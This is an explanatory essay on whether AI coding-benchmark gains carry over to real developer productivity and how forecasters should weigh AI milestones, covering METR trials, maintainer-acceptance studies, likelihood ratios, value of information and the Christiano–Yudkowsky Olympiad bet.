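In the first careful trial, AI slowed experienced developers down despite its gains on benchmarks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the METR-funded study, conducted in early 2025. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

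METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Benchmark scores rose a lot during 2025, so if they are valid, one would expect AI to go from slowing developers down to speeding them up. But both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged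 more people from taking part.

One developer in the trial avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours alone but only two with AI. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that each take two hours alone and 10% less with AI. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the developer withheld the long task, the trial would measure a saving of 10%.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions chosen to favour large effects, it estimated a speed-up of 20%, compared with about 6% in the uncorrected data.

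### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In early 2025, when AI was slowing developers down, the best models could already solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real faults in open-source software. Its automatic grader runs tests on a model's solution but doesn't check whether the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, would accept the code. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass.

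Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions by AI systems released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human solutions that the projects had merged, without knowing whether AI or a person had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this strictness. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the automatic scores.

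A constant gap of 24 points between the automatic score and acceptance would make AI look more useful than it is without changing the trend. A growing gap would be worse for forecasters because it would also make progress look faster than it is. METR found that acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but this is weak evidence. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

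Claude Opus 4 passed the automatic tests on 60 of the 95 problems, compared with 51 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its solutions. Most of the improvement was code that now worked but was still badly written. The models had only one attempt, though, whereas human contributors can revise their code after a review. METR doesn't treat the gap between passing tests and writing mergeable code as a fundamental limit on what models can do.

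Automatic grading can also be too harsh. OpenAI points out that tests developers write for one particular change may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in the problems METR studied. In a small check, maintainers found that the grader had rejected a valid solution for only one of 27 problems.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, built the benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode* to test whether a maintainer would merge the code. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and listed the conditions that any acceptable solution must meet. For example, an agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the fault. One task asked for a new function to print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for only the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output was correct, but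 the solution failed because a later change to the function would have split the message in two.

Opus 4.8 scored highest when the benchmark came out in June 2026, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. A solution that fails any of the maintainers' required conditions scores zero.

FrontierCode is closer to real work than SWE-bench Verified, but its grading still doesn't replace a maintainer's review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading uses hidden tests and a maintainer's written rules. If companies start training models to satisfy such rules, scores could again rise faster than maintainers' approval.

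### More code and somewhat more software

Company records can show what happens when people use AI for all their work over many months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 pull requests.

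AI may not have caused all of this. He and his colleagues compared developers' output before and after they first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate from this comparison was a 46% increase in output at the level of AI use reached in April 2026. Estimates of the average effect since adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

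The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain later.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work through to finished products. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. They studied autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

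| Stage of work | Output relative to before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Part of the rise in lines comes from AI's wordier code, but that doesn't explain why releases rose by only 30% when commits rose by 180%. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 180% includes agents that work alone, which can't publish releases. The other two kinds of tool raised commits by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

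Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps appeared at a faster rate in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

### Where the gains leak away

Demirer and colleagues explain these shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who check it and put it together. In the standard formula with their estimates, if a stage gets x times as much input and human effort stays the same, its output is multiplied by

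y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which gives a y of 1.54 at the next stage. Applying the formula at the four remaining stages gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues measured. If autocomplete produced unlimited code, y at the next stage would be 1.59, and releases would still rise by only 9%. In this model, a tool that helps only with writing code has therefore already delivered nearly all the gain it can, and its score on a test of code writing could keep rising with almost no further effect on releases.

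The model is very simple, and agents did better than it predicts because they also help with later stages. But it explains how a marker that measures the stage AI improves most can rise much more than the outcome it is supposed to indicate, which depends on the stages AI improves least.

Review is one of those stages. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

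New code also has to fit the existing code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. The older projects also used older technology, so their age may not be the only reason for the smaller gain. The smaller gain is consistent with the slowdown in the first METR trial, where the developers worked on mature projects.

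Some developers in METR's second trial said that when they had AI, they took on different tasks that suited its strengths. Doing those tasks faster saves time, but they may be worth less than the tasks they replaced.

Finally, somebody has to want the product. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps that nobody used were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

### Speed-up inside AI companies

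AI research is the output that matters most for a singularity, and the public evidence on it is much weaker than the evidence on ordinary programming. Most of it is researchers' accounts of their own work. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, people often described tools that multiplied their productivity, and one researcher at a leading company expected a system that would add "5x" to coding speed. That figure was a forecast, and it covered coding rather than research as a whole. Staff estimates are a poor substitute for measurement, since the developers in the first METR trial misjudged their own speed by almost 40 percentage points just after doing the work.

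METR studies developers' productivity partly to learn how much AI accelerates AI research. Because its trials have become unreliable, METR is exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' records. These records show what an agent did, but someone still has to estimate how long a person would have taken without the agent.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests carried a detectable trace of AI. The real share is higher, since people can submit AI-written code as their own. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without a detectable trace, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with one. That gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by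 contributor. AI measurably contributes to this work, but the figures don't show whether the research goes any faster.

Public code probably includes little of what companies use to train their best models. Outsiders also can't see how many experiments a company runs, how many fail, how it divides its chips between research and customers, or which unreleased models its staff use. Many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use. Twelve mentioned the advantage this would give over competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computation might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that computation to customers would be a waste. If the interviewees are right, studies of publicly available tools will underestimate the speed-up inside AI companies.

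Gains on tests are also lost at different stages in AI research than in app development. An app needs users, but an AI company can adopt its own better training method at once. Flat app use is therefore weak evidence that AI research isn't speeding up. But choosing experiments and waiting for chips can still slow research.

### A leak or a lag

These losses may be temporary, because people and companies need time to reorganise around AI. Results from the company in He's study support this. Developers' output was 51% higher three months after they started using AI, 55% higher after six months and 99% higher after nine. The company also began to ease the bottleneck in code review. AI reviewed about 19% of pull requests before the change and 84% by the end, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise. He and colleagues compare this to the computers that firms bought from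 the 1970s to the 1990s, which paid off only after firms had changed how they worked.

Newer tools also handle later stages of software development. Agents that work alone raised commits by 34% but pull requests by 72%, because they can open pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages. According to MIT Sloan, they conclude that AI's effect on productivity depends largely on whether it eases the constraints at those stages.

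If gains on tests carried over to real work late, output would follow a different curve than if some gains never carried over. Suppose ability doubles every six months and output follows one year later. Output is always two doublings behind, but it grows at the same rate as ability, so a forecaster can still use the marker by allowing for the delay. If output is instead limited by some stage that AI can't improve, its growth slows while ability keeps doubling, and output falls more doublings behind each year.

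The available data can't yet separate these cases, partly because nobody knows whether recent gains came from better models or from practice. In one attempt to measure the effect of each new model, an invented release date in August 2025 appeared to matter as much as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the more likely explanation. Among people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain fell and then levelled off under two earlier models, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025. But their comparison group came from the year before, so anything else that made programmers busier in late 2025 would look like an effect of the new model.

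The argument that gains in real work lag behind gains on tests is strongest for code review, because AI already does much of it at one company. The argument is weaker for demand, because better coding tools don't give people more time to use new apps.

### A study that could decide it

An employer could test whether gains on tests carry over to real work by randomly assigning its staff to successive models. Suppose a company has 120 teams and four models that score 150, 155, 160 and 165 on Epoch AI's capability index. Each team works with one model for six months, then switches to another chosen at random. All the teams use the same surrounding software and get the same training.

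METR has considered assigning AI by developer instead of by task. This stops developers from withholding tasks, but it makes effects harder to detect and gives developers who might have to work without AI a stronger reason to drop out. That reason is much weaker if everyone gets some model. Assigning AI by team also keeps one person's extra code from piling up on reviewers in the comparison group.

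The researchers would then fit the equation

log(output) = team + period + b × score

The team term accounts for lasting differences between teams, and the period term accounts for anything that affects all teams in the same six months. b measures how much a gain on the marker carries over to output. If b is 0.02, a model that scores five points higher raises output by about 10%.

The researchers should estimate b separately for lines of code, merged changes and finished products. At an AI company, the finished product could be a cut in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed standard. If b is 0.02 for lines of code and zero for finished products, the index is a valid marker of code writing but not of research progress.

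The straight line in the equation is correct only if the index is proportional to the logarithm of output, so the researchers should also estimate each model's effect without assuming a straight line. If the three five-point steps from 150 to 165 raise output by 10%, 5% and 2%, the index still ranks the models correctly, but equal steps on it don't bring equal percentage gains.

Having some teams keep the same model for two years could show whether the gains missing from real work are delayed or lost. If the teams' output kept rising, the cause would be practice or reorganisation, because the model had not changed. If it levelled off within a few months and stayed there, waiting longer would probably not recover the missing gains.

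More teams would make the estimate of each model's effect more precise, but the study would still have only four test scores to compare, and models with different scores also differ in speed, cost and style. The study would therefore need to continue through several generations of models and keep some research teams on outdated ones throughout. A company that believes newer models speed up its research would have to accept slower progress in those teams to test that belief.

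## How much a marker should change a forecast

Even if that study found that real output rises in step with a model's test score, a forecaster would still have to decide how much the next high score or famous theorem should change the probability of a singularity by 2040. To decide this, the forecaster needs to know how much more likely the result was in a world heading for a singularity than in one that isn't. Public arguments about AI milestones tend to skip this question and are mostly about whether a result is impressive.

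### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of seeing the marker if the target is going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the target isn't. By Bayes's rule, the forecaster multiplies the odds on the target by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of a singularity by 2040, which is odds of 1 to 9. A milestone has a 60% chance of arriving this year if a singularity is coming by then, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The ratio of those chances is 2, so when the milestone arrives, the odds become 2 to 9 and the forecast rises to 18%. If the two chances are 60% and 55%, the ratio is 1.09 and the forecast rises only to 10.8%. The milestone may be just as hard and just as famous in the second case, but it would probably have arrived even if no singularity were coming by 2040.

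No technological singularity has happened, so forecasters have no record of how often a milestone precedes one. They have to use a theory of how AI progresses to estimate how likely the milestone would be if a singularity were coming, and how likely if one were not. Two people with different theories can therefore reason correctly about the same event and change their forecasts by different amounts.

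### The value of information

A likelihood ratio tells forecasters what to do once they know how a marker turned out. Choosing what to watch beforehand means averaging over the possible outcomes. The value of information is the forecaster's present uncertainty about the target minus the uncertainty they expect to have after learning the marker's outcome. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a forecast p is

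H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Its unit is the bit. A 50% forecast has an entropy of one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a forecast of 0% or 100% has none. If the marker has a chance q of arriving, and the forecast would become p₁ if it arrived and p₀ if it didn't, then

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

A forecast of 10% has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Suppose a marker has a 50% chance of arriving, and the forecast would rise to 15% if it arrives and fall to 5% if it doesn't. Those forecasts have entropies of 0.610 and 0.286 bits, which average 0.448, so learning whether the marker arrives reduces uncertainty by 0.021 bits on average. If the marker does arrive, though, the forecaster becomes less certain, because 15% is closer to 50% than 10% is.

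If a milestone is 95% likely, its arrival raises the forecast from 10% to 10.5%, and its failure lowers the forecast to 0.5%. This milestone provides only 0.006 bits of information on average, less than a third as much as the coin flip, even though its failure would nearly rule out the target.

The rise to 10.5% is almost the largest possible. The present forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts that would follow if the milestone happened and if it didn't, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Otherwise the forecaster would expect the news to change the forecast in a particular direction on average, and should have changed it already. A milestone that is 95% likely therefore can't raise a 10% forecast above 10/0.95, or 10.53%, even if the target would be impossible without it.

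An expected milestone thus provides little information when it arrives. Relative entropy, another measure of the change, shows where the 0.006 bits come from. It gives about 0.0002 bits for the move from 10% to 10.5% and 0.12 bits for the move from 10% to 0.5%, some 600 times as much. Weighting these by their probabilities, 95% and 5%, gives an average of 0.006 bits again. Nearly all the information comes from the unlikely case where the milestone fails to appear. After an autumn in which AI helped solve hundreds of open mathematical problems, one more solved conjecture is close to an expected milestone, and a year without any would be more informative.

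### Asking people what would change their minds

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used the value of information to search for better forecasting questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-term questions. Each interviewee named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the target. Unlike the canary method, the interviews didn't require one event to help cause the next.

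The team turned the answers from these 24 interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters judged these quickly, then spent about 20 minutes on each question that passed this first round. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about the target if it happened. For comparison, they did the same for ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms.

The forecasting question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, so the figures apply to the singularity only by analogy. Each score below is a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning the answer itself.

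| Event | Origin | Chance of happening | Estimated risk if it happens, relative to before | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6% | 23 times | 6.34% |
| By 2030 AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel or the like | Interviews | 16% | 13 times | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 33% | 2.5 times | 1.68% |
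| An AI passes the Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 43% | 1.1 times | 0.27% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | Platforms | 53% | 1.0 times | 0.14% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been chance. Two popular questions, about AI-made films and language models playing chess, scored 0.00%.

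The Kurzweil–Kapor question comes from a $20,000 bet that Kurzweil made in 2002 with Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur who doubted that any machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their version is much harder than the five-minute games that language models have already won, since each judge questions each candidate for two hours. The superforecasters thought the outcome was nearly a toss-up, but either result would hardly change their view of extinction. The question therefore scored badly for a different reason than the 95% milestone did.

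That position is reasonable for extinction but would be odd for a singularity. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a singularity by 2045 at 10%, agrees with the superforecasters that parity before 2040 has a 53% chance, and would lower the singularity forecast to 1% if parity didn't come by then. Parity would then raise the forecast to 18%, and the question would score about 15% of the maximum, roughly a hundred times its score for extinction.

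Scores also vary with the forecaster. Experts worried about AI gave parity a score of 4.19%, 30 times the superforecasters' figure, though only four of these experts answered. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 16.8%, compared with 0.25% among the superforecasters.

The ninefold figure is fragile. On the question about AI shutting people out of banking and voting, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum. Without it, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the overall advantage would fall to roughly six times. The interview questions had also passed a first round of selection involving the same eight people, while the platform questions only had to be popular. A larger study would probably still find an advantage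 for the interview questions, because users of forecasting platforms mostly pick questions that interest them for their own sake.

### Reading belief changes from market prices

Surveys like this are slow, and they rely on people's guesses about how they would react to news. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured actual reactions using prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of about 30%.

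The team took 293 Polymarket questions whose answers were already known. For each one, an AI model read up to ten earlier news articles and wrote a "crux", an intermediate question that should resolve within a given 30 days and shift opinion on the main question. A separate AI system then worked out when each crux had resolved. The score compares the average price in the 24 hours before that moment, p, with the average in the 24 hours after it, p′:

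score = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]

This is relative entropy again. A price history shows only the outcome that happened, so a single crux's score is not its value of information. But the average score over many cruxes is a fair estimate of their average value of information, just as 0.0002 and 0.12 averaged to 0.006 above.

The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking the best moment with hindsight would have scored 0.129. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007, which is above zero because prices are always moving. Only three of the models did significantly better than random. So finding informative markers is hard even when the target is a few months away and the news contains many clues.

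Small differences in wording mattered a lot. One main question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would come back by 31 December. Claude's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's also required charges. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the resulting price move gave Claude's crux 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux got only 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when traders already expected them.

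By the time a company announces an AI milestone, people who follow the field may have already seen most of the evidence in earlier, weaker models. A forecaster who changes a forecast after the rumour, again after the announcement and again after the confirmation has counted the same evidence three times.

### When beliefs move for bad reasons

Both studies measure changes in belief, so a high score shows that people treat a marker as important, but they may be wrong to do so. Someone who wrongly thinks comets are a sign of bad harvests would still report that a comet has a high value of information, and in a market full of such people the price of grain would jump whenever a comet appeared.

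Dai and colleagues could partly check this because their main questions had known answers. They gave three other AI models the resolved cruxes from Opus 4.6 and asked them to forecast the main outcomes. The average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176, so the cruxes carried information. Nobody can run that check for a singularity, because the outcome isn't known. A prediction market wouldn't help much either, since few traders would lock up their money for decades, and a singularity might make the winnings hard to spend.

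McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to their forecasters once the first questions resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would. There is already some doubt about whether people can predict such changes. Between July 2023 and early 2024, while all the questions were still open, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Both changes were bigger than the group expected from most of the markers on the list.

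### A bet on Olympiad gold

A marker can be useful even when nobody knows which theory is right, as long as its probability differs between the theories. Such markers are hard to find. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues spent eight weeks in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics, looking for questions that would bring the two groups closer to agreement by 2030. One of the best questions was expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

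Progress in many AI capabilities turned out to be a weak crux. The groups' other forecasts suggest this is because both expect most of the capability milestones, so reaching one settles little between them. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

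In an online exchange in November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky found a marker they disagreed about, the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) notes that about 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano expects fairly continuous progress, with heavy investment and visible economic effects before anything like a singularity. Yudkowsky thinks the future is harder to predict and expects less warning.

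In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would reach gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano conceded the bet after Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced gold-level results from an experimental model in July 2025. Both models scored 35 out of 42 and solved the same five problems (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

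The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2. A person who had found the two men's theories equally credible, and who took the percentages as what each theory predicted, should now favour Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 92/84 in Christiano's favour, and the same person would have moved only from 50% to 52% for Christiano's theory. Before the result was known, the expected information from this marker was about 0.011 bits, or about 1% of the one bit needed to settle which theory was right, even though the two men had picked the marker because they disagreed about it.

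Christiano called this one bit of "epistemic credit". He had first written that Yudkowsky should get twice Christiano's weight as a forecaster if Yudkowsky won, but withdrew this because neither of them had thought carefully about the Olympiad and it would be reasonable not to update much. That seems right, since the 16% and 8% were two people's guesses after a few hours at most, and another supporter of either theory might have given very different numbers. Ten independent bets that each favored the same side 2 to 1 would together favor it 1,024 to 1, but bets about AI benchmarks are not independent, so ten of them would be weaker evidence than that.

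Christiano also wrote down in advance how gold would change his other forecasts, which was perhaps more useful than the bet itself. He expected to raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change takes the odds from 1:3 to about 2:3, again a likelihood ratio of 2, which means he considered gold twice as likely in a world with transformative AI by 2040 as in a world without it.

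He also said that a medal would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. That question was more central to the disagreement. Yudkowsky had named events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the end of the world, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. These events would distinguish the two views much better than a medal would, but they may not happen or be ruled out until it is too late for a forecast to matter. When the medal result came in, one commenter said they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

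Traders on a public market about the bet also argued over whether its wording required the AI to exist before the Olympiad or only by the end of the year. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* includes Christiano's clarification that he had meant before the Olympiad.

### What the medal was worth when it came

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was weak evidence because that year's contest happened to have no problems between medium and brutal difficulty, so it couldn't show whether the new models had moved beyond their predecessors. On a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth rated 50, which he calls "brutal". Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40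 in 2024.

On this account, the real advance was reliability. In a single attempt, the models produced five proofs without a gap, written in ordinary language that no program could check for them. Such reliability matters well beyond mathematics, but it is a smaller advance than the headlines claimed. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* distinguished results that would be new information from results that would mostly generate hype, which makes the later verdict harder to dismiss as an excuse.

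Christiano's ratio of 2 and Epoch AI's near-zero update don't conflict, because they start from different dates. In early 2022 almost nobody had seen a machine solve problems like these. By July 2025 AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems from the year before, so much of the surprise had already happened. A forecaster who had not updated since 2022 needed to make the whole change at once, while one who had updated after each earlier result needed to change very little more.

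### What forecasters did when milestones came early

Forecasters rarely write down their likelihood ratios, but their published estimates give a rough idea of them. The table compares some recent forecasts with what happened.

| Marker | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
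| OSWorld (computer use) score at the end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) score at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

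The first row comes from a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) scored three years later. The tournament's experts also gave chances of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models later reached on three benchmarks. Those are mild misses, since events with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, but in each case the experts underestimated AI progress. The institute found the same outside mathematics, in a study where most of the biosecurity experts thought AI would not cross a dangerous threshold until 2030. It did so in early 2025.

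The three rows for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Its respondents were forecasting only a year ahead and did much better, with one large miss. The last two rows come from *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), in which Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The 32% was Todd's own forecast.

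Forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task have moved unevenly. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by about 2061. It also gave a date of 2026 for writing a good high-school essay, which language models were doing about three years early. Yet when Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022, the date for every task had barely changed, at 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 2023 respondents also gave a date of 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of all occupations, a nearly equivalent event. The choice of question therefore made a much larger difference to the forecast than the year of AI progress between the two surveys.

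A smaller set of well-known forecasters changed their forecasts even more oddly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people in every area. Their dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. In 2025, the year of the Olympiad gold, only Todd moved his date earlier. One modelling group's mid-year revision, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), changed the group's dates only slightly, although the group had more evidence.

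The best evidence of ordinary expert opinion comes from a panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panellists forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. After allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' forecast reaches 50% in about 2057.

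The panel has twice rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. During the second survey, METR published a time horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that nearly reached the panel's forecast for the end of the year.

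### Too little updating, or weak evidence

One reading is that forecasters updated too little. Someone who is repeatedly surprised in the same direction is wrong about the pace of progress, and a date for AGI based on the same view is probably wrong too. The panel's forecasts for the time horizon support this. The experts expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend. But their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Getting from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so their forecast implies at least 29 months per doubling. The experts seem to have followed the trend for eight months and then assumed, without an obvious reason, that it would slow to a quarter of its speed. Superforecasters, who said 2028, were more consistent.

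Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar in their sceptics, who tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption works well for most questions, which may be why superforecasters do well on them, but it is a poor guide to a quantity that has been doubling for years.

The other reading is that the milestones were weak evidence about the broad target. The panel defines AGI as beating strong professionals in every desk job, so its date depends on the occupation that AI masters last. A longer horizon on software tasks shows little about that occupation. By this argument, a forecaster could have been badly wrong about the Olympiad, learned from the error, and still had good reason to leave the 2050 forecast unchanged.

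How much the panel should have changed its forecast depends on the milestone's likelihood ratio. Its experts gave AGI by 2039 a 25% chance, assuming it comes this century. An early milestone with a ratio of 1.1 would raise that to 27%, a change that would be hard to notice in a survey. A ratio of 2 would raise it to 40%, and a ratio of 3 to 50%. The panel published no ratios, so an outsider can't say that its experts updated incorrectly. Weak evidence can't excuse the time-horizon forecasts, though, because their marker and target are the same quantity.

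Asking forecasters for the ratios in advance would help. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts and ten superforecasters said how hypothetical test results would change their forecasts of AI progress and its effects. If one of those results occurs, anyone can compare the change each forecaster predicted with the change they actually make.

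Another check, which needs no ratios, is whether forecasts stay the same on average. Careful forecasters should expect possible rises in their probability for a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040, to balance possible falls, after weighting each by its size and likelihood. Dai and colleagues found that Polymarket prices pass this test, since across 2,088 cruxes the average price afterwards almost exactly matched the price before. A panel could apply the test to hundreds of AI questions at once. If the probabilities of faster progress kept rising from one survey to the next on most questions, the forecasters would be absorbing news too slowly. A steady rise on one question would be much weaker evidence, because even a perfect forecaster's estimate tends to rise when the event is going to happen.
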